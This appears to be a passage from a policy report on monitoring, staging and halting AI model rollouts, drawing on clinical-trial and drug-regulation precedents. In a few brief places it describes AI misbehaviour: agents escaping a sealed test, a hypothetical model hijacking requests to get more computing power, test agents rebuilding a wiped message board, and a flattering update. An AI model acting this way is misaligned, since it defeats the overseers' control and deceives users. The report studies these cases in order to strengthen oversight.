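Early measurements of emotional dependence can be misleading. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to versions of a model that tried more or less hard to form a relationship with them. Participants talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the first session, they rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than versions that kept their distance, on a 100-point scale.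 By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points.

Participants' sadness when conversations ended rose by about 2 points a week, and faster with the relationship-seeking versions. Most of the rise came in the last week, when people were about to lose access, so a three-week trial would have missed most of it. A developer that tested only first conversations would have seen the appeal but not the rise in sadness. The month of use had no detectable benefit for participants' mental or social health.

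Longer studies follow people for about a year, but give weaker evidence about cause. A five-week experiment in 2024 found no measurable rise in dependence on AI. A year later, Suh, Hadley and Saha surveyed 114 of the participants for *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026). They asked about problematic use, meaning use that a person finds hard to control and that interferes with the rest of life. People who had earlier reported stronger motives for using AI, whether for escape, company, entertainment or practical help, scored higher on problematic use. The researchers measured it only once, so they can't tell how much of it developed during the year.

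In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a site where people talk to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about 12 months later. Those who kept up intensive use had slightly lower well-being, mostly because they spent less time with other people. But nearly two-thirds did not answer again, and unhappy people may simply use companions more. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults in four countries for a year. Chatbot use predicted later loneliness on a single question about emotional isolation, but not on a broader measure of social connection.

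A board could therefore get its first warning of dependence from a randomised comparison only after a rollout had run for about a month. Nobody could look for lasting harm until the rollout had run for a year or more, and the results so far would probably not meet a stopping rule.

### Learning, jobs and shared beliefs

Some effects on learning show within a week if researchers test for them. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay about it, and randomly decided who could use AI. The students then took tests without AI, one immediately and one a week later. Those who had been allowed to use AI scored higher on the first test and kept a smaller gain on the second. The gain lasted for students who had used AI as a tutor and faded for students who had let it write for them.

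A board that saw only the immediate test would have missed that difference. But a gain that fades is not yet a harm. If letting AI write for years weakens a pupil's ability to think through a problem, a board couldn't detect that from one assignment, and if it relied on annual exams, it would get only one result a year.

Evidence about jobs arrives more slowly still. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used records from a large American payroll company and found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13%, relative to less exposed work, since generative AI came into wide use. The paper appeared 33 months after the launch of ChatGPT. In the same year, Humlum and Vestergaard's *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* found almost no effect on pay or hours among 25,000 Danish workers. A board that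 waited for such studies would have let a rollout run for almost three years, then received conflicting results that covered AI in general and not the specific model it was overseeing.

Harm to shared beliefs is the hardest kind to detect during a staged rollout. Kirk and colleagues found that four weeks of conversation shifted what participants believed about whether AI is conscious, so a trial can detect a change in individuals within a month. Harm to society would involve a much wider change, such as millions of people coming to hold the same mistaken view or losing trust in reliable sources. Beliefs also spread to non-users, so after a few years there may be no control group left. No rollout of plausible length would produce enough evidence for a board to halt it over this kind of harm.

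### What a year's delay costs

ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users in October 2025, according to Tech.eu's *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman*. By late September 2026 OpenAI had 1.2 billion weekly users in all, according to its *DevDay 2026 Recap*. At that rate of growth, if a harm takes a year to surface, about 400 million more people will have started using the product by then, or more than a million a day. If the harm eventually affects one user in 10,000, the year's delay adds about 40,000 people to those affected. The true number is probably higher, because some new users replaced people who stopped using ChatGPT during the year.

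Staged release helps less when a harm is slow to appear. Suppose a first group gets a model three months before everyone else, and a harm takes 12 months to appear. When the board sees it in the first group, everyone else has been using the model for nine months. The warning is still valuable, because most of them may not have been harmed yet. But to see the harm before general release, the board would have to hold the first stage for a year. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose comparing the time it takes to build a model with the time it takes to check it. This doesn't solve the problem, because a team can finish its review on schedule before a slow harm has begun.

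### Medicine's late harms

Drug regulators have the same problem, because trials before approval are too short and too small to reveal every harm. Merck's painkiller Vioxx went on sale in the United States in 1999. The next year, a trial of about 8,000 arthritis patients found heart attacks in 0.4% of those on Vioxx and 0.1% of those on naproxen, an older painkiller. The trial had no placebo group, and Merck argued that naproxen had protected the heart.

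The question stayed open until September 2004, when the monitoring board of a different trial recommended stopping that trial. It tested Vioxx against a placebo to see whether the drug prevented bowel polyps. *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial* (Bresalier et al., 2005) reports that 46 of 1,287 patients on Vioxx had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 26 of 1,299 on the placebo. The difference became apparent after about 18 months of treatment. Merck withdrew the drug worldwide more than five years after its launch, by which time tens of millions of people had taken it.

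A monitoring board's work ends with its trial, and regulators rely mainly on surveillance after approval. Doctors and patients report suspected side effects, and American drug companies must pass on serious, unexpected ones within 15 days. Analysts then look for conditions that are reported unusually often with one drug. This works well for rare, striking harms, like the folded bowels that led to the first rotavirus vaccine's withdrawal about a year after its approval, but badly for heart attacks. Heart attacks are common among older people with arthritis, so a doctor who sees one has little reason to blame the patient's painkiller.

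In 2007 Congress told the FDA to build a system for detecting drug harms that doesn't depend on someone first suspecting them. The system, Sentinel, uses insurance and medical records to compare people who take a drug with similar people who don't. The agency can then order a new warning or a further study.

An AI board would need to continue in the same way after general release, by which time a trial board would have disbanded. Complaints and incident reports could serve the purpose that doctors' reports serve for drugs. The board would have no equivalent of Sentinel, because nobody holds both the conversations and the hospital records of a chatbot's users. The harms people worry about most, such as loneliness and lost skills, also resemble heart attacks more than folded bowels, because they are common anyway and each case has other possible causes.

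### Whether leading indicators can help

A leading indicator is something measurable now that predicts a later harm. Using one means relying on a surrogate endpoint, but a board may have little choice when the harm itself takes a year to show.

Suh and colleagues suggest that people's motives for using AI could serve as an early warning of problematic use. What people used AI for explained more of the link to problematic use than how often they used it, and using it to manage feelings mattered most. A developer could estimate these motives from its logs. However, the follow-up survey asked about motives and problems at the same time, so the problems may have come first. Strong motives of every kind, including purely practical ones, predicted problems, so the indicator might only identify enthusiastic users. A sample of 114 people is also too small to set a threshold for a billion users.

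Time spent using AI, the most obvious indicator of harm, looks like a poor one. When Zhao and colleagues paid people to give up AI for two weeks, loneliness fell more among those who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, but their daily minutes of use made no difference. Some effects also appeared late. Participants who had abstained felt more competent and more in control of their lives two weeks after the experiment, but not at its end. A board that tracked only daily minutes and stopped measuring when the experiment ended would have missed both the link with account age and the late effects.

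Nobody can know that an indicator predicts a harm until they have waited for the harm at least once. An indicator of a slow harm therefore can't protect the first people exposed to it, though it can protect later users if it also predicts the harm for later models. To find out, a board would have to recruit a random sample of users at each stage, measure many possible indicators at the start, and keep in touch with those people for years.

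A board does not need to wait before acting on fast harms. An agent that escapes a sealed test has already defeated a safeguard, even if it attacks no one, and that is reason enough to stop the test while someone finds out how it escaped. A rise in the number of people who use a model to manage their feelings is much weaker evidence of harm, because some of them may benefit. It could justify delaying the next stage for a month, about the time Kirk and colleagues needed to detect growing attachment, and running a randomised comparison before more people get access.

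## Monitoring a model that keeps changing

A month-long comparison of two groups of users depends on the model staying the same throughout. Drug investigators can usually take this for granted, because the last bottle of tablets matches the first. AI developers often change a model while people are using it. If a developer makes twenty updates a year, each version lasts about 18 days. Kirk and colleagues found that most of the rise in their participants' sadness came in the fourth week. At that rate of updates, the participants would have been using a second version by then.

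Monitoring short-lived versions also requires more users. A board comparing two groups of three million people for a month would usually detect a doubling in the rate of an event that normally affects 10 in a million people a month. With only 18 days of data, it would need about five million people in each group.

### What changes, and what remains of the evidence

*Rethinking clinical trials for medical AI with dynamic deployments of adaptive systems* (Rosenthal, Beecy and Sabuncu, 2025) lists ways a medical AI system can change after release. Engineers may retrain the model, switch to another supplier's, rewrite its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives with every conversation), add safety filters or give it new tools. The table also includes changes to the model's memory of past conversations and to the documents it searches.

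| What changes | Effect on behaviour | What remains of earlier evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Any reply can change, even on subjects the engineers did not mean to affect | Little, until a comparison shows that the versions behave alike |
| System prompt | The same model takes on a new tone or new priorities | Most evidence about what the model is able to do, but little about its manner with users |
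| Tools | The model can act where it could previously only advise | Evidence about plain conversation, but not about harm to outsiders |
| Memory | Replies depend on what a user said weeks ago | Evidence about new users, but not about long-standing ones |
| Safety filter | Some requests meet a refusal or go to another model | Evidence about requests that the filter treats as before |
| Reference documents | Answers change when someone edits the documents | Evidence about questions whose documents are the same |

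A company that builds its product on another company's model may not know when that model has changed. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, points out that a supplier's new version can change how a product behaves even when the product's own code stays the same. A board would have the same difficulty with an unannounced update, so it would need a log of every change, with the date and the share of users affected. To check the log, it could send the product the same few thousand test prompts every day and look for a sudden shift in the replies.

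The board also has to decide when a changed model is a new intervention, and the best test is whether the change could plausibly affect the harm the board is monitoring. For a board that monitors replies to suicidal users, an instruction to sound warmer creates a new intervention, but a new filter on questions about malware does not. Similarly, American law generally requires a new application to the FDA when a change to a medical device could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. The apparent size of a change is a poor guide, since OpenAI wrongly expected its April 2025 update to GPT-4o to have subtle effects.

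### Freezing the version or starting again

The simplest response is to freeze the model while the board monitors it, as Salini and colleagues do in their trial of a chatbot for heart-surgery patients. Everyone then knows which version produced the results. Rosenthal and colleagues say this is usual in medicine, where developers train a model, lock it, deploy it and seldom update it.

A freeze also preserves the model's faults. Anthropic returned Claude Fable 5 to service by training a new classifier, which a strict freeze would have forbidden. A board would have to allow urgent safety repairs and check that changes labeled as repairs were not ordinary upgrades.

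A frozen model can also get worse, because the conditions it is used in keep changing. Dolin and colleagues distinguish three ways this happens to AI that predicts illness. The patients may change, for instance because a hospital starts serving an older population. The illness may become more or less common, as flu does with the seasons. Or the right answer for the same patient may change because doctors adopt new guidelines. Chatbot users change too, as they learn what the product will do and come to rely on it for different things.

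The second response is to let the developer update the model and to start collecting evidence again after each material change. This treats each version fairly but may never produce a result. Nercessian, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models*, note that a new version may be ready before the trial of the old one has finished, and consider a full trial of every version unaffordable. Salini and colleagues expect patient recruitment alone to take over a year.

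Restarting the count also lets the developer escape a bad result. If harm is approaching the stopping boundary, the developer can release an update and the count returns to zero. A board could prevent this by letting reassuring results lapse at each material change but carrying over signs of harm until the developer shows that the update removed the cause. This is hard on a developer that has fixed the fault, but such a developer should be able to prove it.

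### False alarms across versions

Each new version needs its own safety test, and each test can raise a false alarm. Suppose all twenty updates in a year are harmless, and the board tests each one for harm at the 5% level. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

The board could make every test stricter by using a level of 0.25% per update, which would bring the chance of any false alarm during the year back down to about 5%. But a test that detects a particular harm 80% of the time at the 5% level would detect it only 37% of the time at the 0.25% level. To get back to 80%, the board would need a little more than twice as many users in each comparison.

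The specimen rule for suicidal conversations has the same problem. It wrongly holds up a stage about 2.3% of the time, which seemed tolerable for one model passing through three stages. With twenty updates a year, there would be sixty tests and a 75% chance of at least one needless hold. A developer could probably accept a few days' delay, but a board that withdrew models this readily would soon lose credibility. Withdrawing a model should therefore require much stronger evidence than holding a stage.

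Dolin and colleagues recommend methods that control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of alarms that are false. A board using a 10% rate would accept that about one alarm in ten might be false, instead of trying to avoid any false alarm all year. Some of these methods don't require knowing the number of tests in advance, which suits a product with no fixed release schedule.

They also suggest testing whether performance has fallen by more than a stated tolerance, so that a trivial decline does not count. As in the specimen rule, the board should measure the decline from a fixed reference version.

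The developer could also combine its changes into four releases a year, which would reduce the chance of a false alarm at the 5% level from 64% to 19%. But when a combined release does harm, as OpenAI's GPT-4o update did, it is harder to know which change to undo.

### Changes approved in advance

The third response is to approve a range of changes in advance. The FDA does this for medical devices through predetermined change control plans, in which the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make and how it will test them. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device. If it authorises both, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time.

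Congress wrote these plans into law for all medical devices, and they are optional. The FDA issued guidance for devices containing AI in December 2024, and the current version is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). Officials explained the details in a webinar, FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025). A plan should have three parts:

- The description of modifications lists each planned change. It states whether the change will happen automatically or by hand, and whether it will apply to every device or only to some.
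- The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will manage its data, retrain the model, evaluate the result and release the update. It fixes the pass marks in advance.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together, against the device with none of them.

The agency gives the example of an imaging system, used with an imaging drug, that highlights possible cancers in real time. The plan allows the manufacturer to retrain the model to work faster, as long as its accuracy stays above a set level. The manufacturer makes it 20% faster with no loss of accuracy and releases the update without asking again. It then wants a version for a different dose of the drug. The plan doesn't cover this change, which could affect safety, so the manufacturer must apply again.

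A planned change also falls outside the plan if it fails its tests or the manufacturer departs from the agreed method. Changes must keep the device within its intended use. The FDA's Jessica Paulsen has complained that some companies "shoot for the moon" by trying to modify that use, according to RAPS's *FDA official discusses use cases, limits*. MedTech Dive reported that the agency's draft guidance for devices in general asked for "a few, specific modifications" that companies can test, rather than every change they might conceivably make.

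Such a plan resembles a stopping rule, because the manufacturer commits to a pass mark before seeing the results. An AI board could use one for small, frequent changes. For example, it might approve in advance any new safety filter that catches more dangerous requests while refusing no more than a stated share of harmless ones. New weights would rarely qualify, because they can change any reply and nobody could list the effects beforehand. New tools would often not qualify either, because they would extend what the product is for. The plan would spare the board much routine work, but the board would still have to gather new evidence on the updates most likely to do harm.

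Once the FDA has authorised a plan, the manufacturer decides whether each update has met the criteria and files the analysis in its own records. Lee, Choi and colleagues, in *Co-Lifecycle Governance for Learning Medical AI*, object that this places substantial trust in companies to monitor themselves. They add that the plans provide less structure for unplanned changes, such as a gradual decline in performance as patients or hospitals change, and they consider these changes the most likely to create risk. A monitoring board could address the first objection by insisting on seeing the test results before each update is released. To address the second, it would have to keep testing the product between updates.

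The FDA has little experience applying these plans to chatbots. Its guidance covers generative AI but makes no specific recommendations for it. In August 2026 the agency asked for advice on regulating medical devices that use generative AI, including how to monitor them after release (FDA, 2026). Its discussion paper suggests that manufacturers may need to monitor the underlying general-purpose model as well as their own product (Katten, *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach*). The paper proposes no change in policy (Innolitics, *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper*, 2026) and drew more than 500 comments (RAPS, *GenAI*). After it appeared, MedTech Dive reported that no medical device on the American market yet used generative AI in a regulated way.

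### Updating the model inside a trial

Rosenthal and colleagues propose dynamic deployment, in which a medical AI system keeps changing during a trial. They treat updates as part of the trial rather than as interruptions, and evaluate the whole arrangement, including the model, its users, the user interface and the process that produces the updates. The system learns from signals such as readmissions within 30 days, the time doctors spend on each note, expert reviews and patient surveys. Investigators use the same signals to see whether patients are doing better or worse.

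Investigators can still randomise patients when a system keeps changing, for example by assigning half to care from the system and half to usual care. The result would show whether a hospital gains by adopting the system together with its updates. This is probably more useful to a hospital choosing a product than an evaluation of a version that no longer exists.

A board deciding whether to halt a particular version would learn less. Suppose one bad version doubles the rate of some harm for five days, about as long as the GPT-4o update lasted. The rate for the whole year would rise by only 1.4%, which a comparison of yearly totals would almost certainly miss. Dynamic deployment would therefore need a separate check on each version, which would bring back the problem of false alarms.

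Learning from feedback also creates a conflict between improving the system and monitoring it. If engineers train a model on patient satisfaction, a rise in satisfaction may mean only that the model has learned to please people, as happened with the GPT-4o update. A board should keep at least one important outcome out of training, so that it can judge the model by a measure the model was not trained to improve.

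Rosenthal and colleagues find a precedent in early drug trials that use each patient's outcome to decide what the next patient receives, a method that statisticians developed more than 30 years ago. The comparison is useful but limited, because the drugs in those trials stay the same, while in dynamic deployment the treatment itself changes. *Clinical Trial Design and Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 review, also raises the concern that an update during a trial could endanger patients before anyone has validated it.

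Rosenthal and colleagues acknowledge most of the proposal's practical limits. Patient outcomes are hard to collect, and many leading models belong to suppliers that don't let hospitals alter them. The risks of continual learning may outweigh the benefits for surgical robots or systems that act without human supervision. By that reasoning, AI agents that act alone would be poor candidates for it.

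### Reusing earlier trial data

A less radical idea is to keep the parts of an old trial that still apply. BRIDGE, a method from Nercessian and colleagues, is for models that flag high-risk patients for an intervention such as an extra scan. A patient flagged by both the old and new versions would get the same care under either, so investigators can reuse the old trial's results for such patients and need to recruit mainly people whom only the new version flags.

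The saving depends on how often the versions agree. An earlier model trained to assess breast-cancer risk had flagged 46.6% of the mammograms that a newer one rated in the riskiest 5%. In a simulated series of screening trials, reusing the data cut the number of new patients needed by 46.6% and saved more than $2.8 million. Another early model, trained to assess breast density, had flagged only 2.5% of those mammograms, so its data would have been almost useless.

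Reuse is valid only under certain conditions:

- The two trials draw on similar patients, with similar rates of disease and similar responses to treatment.
- They define and measure the outcome in the same way.
- A flag leads to the same intervention in both.
- Clinicians follow the models' advice to the same extent.
- The information that both models use is measured identically.

These conditions become harder to meet as the old data age. Reuse also carries chance results from the first trial into later evaluations. If the patients whom both versions flagged happened to do unusually well, each later version that reuses their data will look better than it is.

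BRIDGE does not transfer easily to a general chatbot. A risk model affects patients only through the decision that follows its flag, so two versions can be compared by whether they lead to the same decision. A chatbot affects users through the conversation itself. Two versions seldom give identical replies, and after the first difference the user may respond differently too. BRIDGE would suit a safety filter better. If an old and a new filter both send a conversation to the same reference model, the earlier evidence about what happens next could still apply.

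### How often anyone checks

Medicine has some of the strongest rules for testing AI, but much less consistent monitoring afterwards. A review cited by Dolin and colleagues found a surveillance plan for only 9% of FDA-registered AI health tools. They write that existing monitoring is often manual and sporadic, and relies on averages that can hide a decline in performance for one group of patients.

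Hospitals do more monitoring than that figure might suggest. In 2024, among American hospitals that used AI to predict outcomes such as a patient's risk of deterioration, 58% evaluated or monitored all or most of their models after introducing them, and about 20% did so for some or a few. Nearly all the rest, 18%, did not know whether they did. The two sets of figures measure different things, since a hospital can monitor a tool whose manufacturer had no plan to. A hospital that checks a tool once a year would also count as monitoring it, although a tool updated every 18 days would go through about twenty versions in that time.

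No newer survey seems to have updated either figure. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment* (Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 22 studies and found that hospitals and regulators still underuse continuous surveillance. By the end of 2025 the FDA had authorised more than 1,451 devices that use AI. Most of the monitoring figures concern narrow predictive tools with a measurable right answer, which are much easier to monitor than a chatbot.

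## What halting a released model can and cannot undo

A board that detects harm in time can order a halt, which might stop new people from getting the model, stop current users from using it, recall copies that others hold, or repair harm that has already happened. When Merck withdrew Vioxx, it could end sales and tell patients to stop taking the drug, but it could not reverse heart attacks. With AI, whether a halt can achieve even the first three effects depends on how the developer released the model.

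### What a halt reaches

| How people use the model | Stop new users | Stop present use | Recall copies | Repair harm already done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the developer's servers | Yes | Yes, often within a day | Unnecessary, unless someone has stolen or leaked the weights | No |
| Inside other firms' products | Yes, if the product relies on the developer's servers | Same condition; otherwise the firm must cooperate | Only if firms that hold the weights delete them | No, and the developer may not know who the users are |
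| Through agents already running | Yes | Partly: other systems may still carry out the agent's instructions | Partly: someone can restart the agent's program elsewhere | No: sent messages and completed payments remain |
| From downloaded weights | Only on the developer's own site | No | No | No |

OpenAI's rollback of the flattering GPT-4o update took about a day because the model ran on OpenAI's servers. The rollback could not reverse anything users had already done on the model's advice, such as leaving a job.

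Some companies build products that send requests to the developer's servers through an API, a connection that lets one program use another. The developer can halt this use by refusing the requests. Other companies hold the weights themselves, and O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to require these companies in advance to comply with any halt. Perez points out that outsiders can't easily confirm that a company has deleted a model, even under a legal order, because people can copy weights quickly. The US Federal Trade Commission ordered Everalbum, a photo-app company, to delete models it had developed using customers' facial data without proper consent, and Perez notes that the order relied on the company's sworn statement.

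Agents are harder to stop than chatbots because an agent depends on several systems, often run by different companies. Perez lists six places where someone could intervene: the model, its connections to tools, the server running the agent's program, the servers running the model, the chips and the power supply. None is enough on its own. If the developer stops the model, other systems may still carry out instructions it has already issued. If someone cuts off one tool, the agent's program may switch to another. Cutting the power may destroy the logs that investigators need.

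People can make some of an agent's actions reversible if they plan ahead. Perez suggests a compulsory delay before certain actions become final. For example, a bank would hold a transfer before settling it, and a deleted file would stay recoverable. The delay would leave time for a halt to work, but it would also slow every legitimate transfer, so Perez would limit it to actions that could do serious harm.

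### From limiting users to full shutdown

In 2023, O'Brien and colleagues gave what appears to be the first systematic account of these options. Their five kinds of correction include many smaller steps. A developer can block one user or admit only approved users. It can reduce how much of a conversation the model takes into account, filter its answers, or stop it from browsing the web. Shutdown can range from taking the model off the market to destroying it, and a developer can forbid the model's return until an independent review approves it.

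Containment stops a problem from spreading, while remediation fixes its cause. Suppose someone uses a model to design a dangerous virus. Closing that person's account contains the problem only if the design has not already circulated. If it has, remediation can still prevent the next case, but it may require retraining the model and long testing.

In one hypothetical case, a partial halt fails. A model starts giving users irrelevant answers, and an automatic rule cuts off everyone except a short list of essential customers. Those customers still get irrelevant answers because the model is hijacking their requests to obtain more computing power. It is the middle of the night, so the head of the security team orders a full shutdown without waking the chief executive, using authority the plan had given the team in advance.

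Developers have since used several of these corrections. Besides the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI began moving some sensitive conversations to another model partway through in September 2025, regardless of which model the user had chosen (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*). Anthropic brought back Fable 5 with a new classifier.

Preparation for halting a released model has advanced less. Perez finds nothing in the current safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI about halting a model that is already running, although Anthropic's framework mentioned withdrawal as a last resort in 2025. The AI Kill Switch Act would require large developers to be able to stop a model from producing output, end access to it, suspend a particular pattern of use and shut it down. The bill would give legal force to roughly a shorter version of the 2023 list, but Congress has not passed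 it.

### How often anybody stops a harmful system

Perez tried to measure how often people stop AI systems that are doing harm, using the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near-harms. After setting aside 80 incidents to develop the method, Perez had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classify the other 1,400. Using the same summaries and news reports, and without seeing each other's answers, the models judged whether AI was central to the harm, what stopped the system, and whether anyone could have stopped it. Perez resolved some of their disagreements personally and the rest by rules fixed in advance, and excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental.

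Nothing stopped the system in 972 of the remaining 1,213 incidents (80%). In the other 241, companies withdrew or suspended their own systems in 76 cases, government agencies stopped the system in 58, courts in 41, and platforms or cloud providers in 34. Automatic cut-offs inside the system, the nearest thing to a kill switch, stopped it in only 32.

In 340 of the 972 unstopped incidents, somebody could have stopped the system and didn't. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but either the legal authority or the technical means was missing, and Perez divided these incidents accordingly.

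| Type of harm | Authority missing | Technical means missing | Share missing authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20% |

Systems that acted largely on their own were also more likely to lack the technical means to interrupt the harm (30 of 35 cases). In 18 of the 51 cases without technical means, a chatbot or similar system had contributed to physical harm, mostly through self-harm or bad medical advice. A law giving a board authority to halt the system would not have been enough in those cases, because nobody had a working way to interrupt the harm.

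The finding about authority is weaker than it looks in the table. Perez told the models to count harm from AI-generated content spread on platforms, such as deepfakes, as a lack of authority. Claude cited that rule in 331 of the 506 cases in the authority column. If all 331 counted as technical gaps instead, the share missing authority would fall from 80% to 28%. That is an extreme assumption, but Perez accepts that reliably screening such content is not technically feasible, so some of these cases could reasonably count as technical gaps.

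The 80% figure is more reliable. In about 80% of incidents, the two models agreed on what, if anything, had stopped the system, compared with 60% for whether a stop was feasible. Among the 677 incidents they classified the same way on every question, 83% had no stop. But two models can make the same mistake. Perez rechecked 24 difficult cases on which they had agreed and found that 5 needed correcting.

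The database also leaves out most successes, since few people report a harm that someone prevented. And Perez counted a stop only if it interrupted the harm. When a security robot ran into a small child at a shopping mall, the mall took its robots out of service within days, but Perez didn't count this as a stop because the collision was over. A monitoring board would often act too late for the first victims but in time to protect others. The 80% is therefore evidence that people rarely interrupt a harm under way, but not of how often withdrawing a product would protect the next person.

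### The harm that stopping does

A halt also hurts people who depend on the model. O'Brien and colleagues warn that in some industries a sudden shutdown could kill people. They want developers and customers to agree beforehand on a fallback, such as an older model, ordinary software or human staff. They also want developers to contact safety-critical customers first. Human staff can take over only if they can still do the job, which is another reason to worry about doctors losing skills while they use AI.

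Perez would require hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a minimum service without AI, enough to sort patients by urgency, authorise payments or keep water flowing. How operators stop a system also matters. In a chemical plant, they shut equipment down in a set order because an abrupt shutdown can cause the leak they are trying to prevent. Similarly, an agent halfway through moving a company's records might need to finish or reverse the move before anyone switches it off.

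The people most at risk from a companion chatbot may also suffer most from its removal. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) cites research finding that some users of the Replika app experienced its removal of erotic role-play in 2023 as their companion's death. In the British trial by Kirk and colleagues, participants' sadness at the end of conversations rose most when they were about to lose access. A board worried about dependence might therefore do better to close the product to new users and give existing ones time to leave. But if a model encourages self-harm, any delay in shutting it down could be fatal.

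### The withdrawal and return of GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, notes that there was no transition period, so each user lost the old models on receiving the new one. After an outcry, Altman promised the next day to restore GPT-4o for subscribers, and by 12 August all paying users could select it again. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes Altman calling the sudden removal "a mistake".

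Lai analysed 1,482 English-language #Keep4o posts from that week. About 27% expressed emotional attachment to the model, and 13% described depending on it for things such as work. Many objected to losing the choice as much as to losing the model, and posts that complained about the lost choice were more likely to demand rights for users. The posts came from only 381 accounts, when ChatGPT had some 700 million weekly users, so they can't show how common these feelings were.

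OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o to spare users a confusing menu of models, not for safety reasons. But days earlier the company had acknowledged that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency, so when users protested and OpenAI restored the model, it brought back a known fault. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model built to respond to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its removal. If so, the fault that justifies a halt could also lead users to campaign against it, and a board should not treat users' loyalty as evidence that a model is safe.

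OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT for the second time on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice. Users protested again, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports, but this withdrawal lasted. By then OpenAI could offer newer models with an adjustable tone, and it said only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure understates how many people wanted the model, because free users had not regained access to it in August 2025. Notice and an acceptable replacement probably made the second withdrawal easier to sustain. An emergency halt may allow neither, so a board should expect pressure like that of August 2025.

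Other companies could still use GPT-4o through the API after both withdrawals, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. But Wu reports that OpenAI removed the API's regularly updated version four days after the February retirement, and that the newest fixed version still available dated from November 2024. A safety order would have to name every version and every route to it. A developer that might need to roll back must also keep the earlier version working.

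### Holding the step that cannot be undone

The power to hold the next stage of a staged release matters most just before an irreversible step. Suppose a fault does 10 units of harm a month and takes three months to detect. If the developer hosts the model and withdraws it once the fault is detected, the total harm is about 30 units. If the developer publishes the weights on the first day and people use them for two years, the total harm is 240 units.

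A board that sees a 5% chance of such a fault can expect to prevent 5% of the difference, or 10.5 units of harm, by requiring three months of hosted use before publication. It should require the wait if people would lose less than that in benefits during the delay. Waiting prevents less harm with a hosted model, because the developer can still withdraw it later.

This calculation assumes that hosted use would reveal the fault, but it might not, because people who download a model can train it further and remove its safeguards. O'Brien and colleagues add that people find ways to get more out of a model long after its release, for example by connecting it to new tools. Before allowing publication, a board would therefore also need tests on copies that experts had deliberately modified. OpenAI delayed its gpt-oss models for further safety tests at the right stage, before publication, though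 it made that decision itself.

Other steps are partly irreversible. The developer loses some control when it gives weights to a business partner, and an agent with permission to make payments can do things that nobody can reverse. Dependence on a model also builds gradually. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many other products relied on them. GPT-4o, by contrast, had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when OpenAI first removed it.

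For models with downloadable weights, blocking the release achieves almost everything a halt can. Rosenbacke and colleagues' proposal includes no power to withdraw a model, and this omission therefore matters mainly for hosted models.

### What a restart rule needs

In July 2026 OpenAI rebuilt the server that its test agents had crashed, then restarted the tests within days. The rebuild wiped the agents' message board, but by the day after the restart the agents had a new one. A restart rule should require the developer to preserve the evidence and explain the cause before resuming. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep the model's weights and operating records when the government orders a stop.

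The rule also has to specify who decides whether to restart. During the pandemic, several companies paused vaccine trials after a participant fell ill. In such cases, according to O'Brien and colleagues, the safety board investigates and can recommend restarting, staying stopped, or resuming slowly with more tests. Regulators then review its advice. AstraZeneca needed approval from regulators in Brazil, India, Japan, South Africa and Britain to continue one of its trials. A chatbot released worldwide could also need approval from several regulators, so governments would need to agree beforehand whether one regulator's approval is enough for the others.

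The hardest choice is whether a halt should continue when nobody can prove that the model is safe or unsafe. O'Brien and colleagues want an "extremely high bar" for bringing back a model that could cause a catastrophe, with outside testers involved. Perez wants emergency orders to expire after a short period unless the authority shows again that they are necessary. These proposals put the burden of proof on opposite sides, but a rule could apply one after the other. A halt based on early signs might lapse after, say, 14 days unless the board confirms the fault. If the board confirms it, the developer would have to show that the repair works, as in the specimen rule for suicidal conversations.

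Some faults may be impossible to fix, so the rule should set a date by which the developer either passes the tests or permanently retires the model. This lets customers plan. Many contracts also promise customers a minimum uptime. O'Brien and colleagues recommend an exception for safety halts, so that developers don't feel pressure to bring back a dangerous model to meet that promise.

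## Whether it is right to continue while harm is uncertain

A staged release exposes people to a model before anyone knows whether it will harm them. A clinical trial does the same with a treatment, and medical ethicists have argued for half a century about what makes that acceptable. Their usual answer is equipoise, which means uncertainty about which treatment is better, but they disagree about who has to be uncertain, and some think the requirement is a mistake.

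### Whose uncertainty counts

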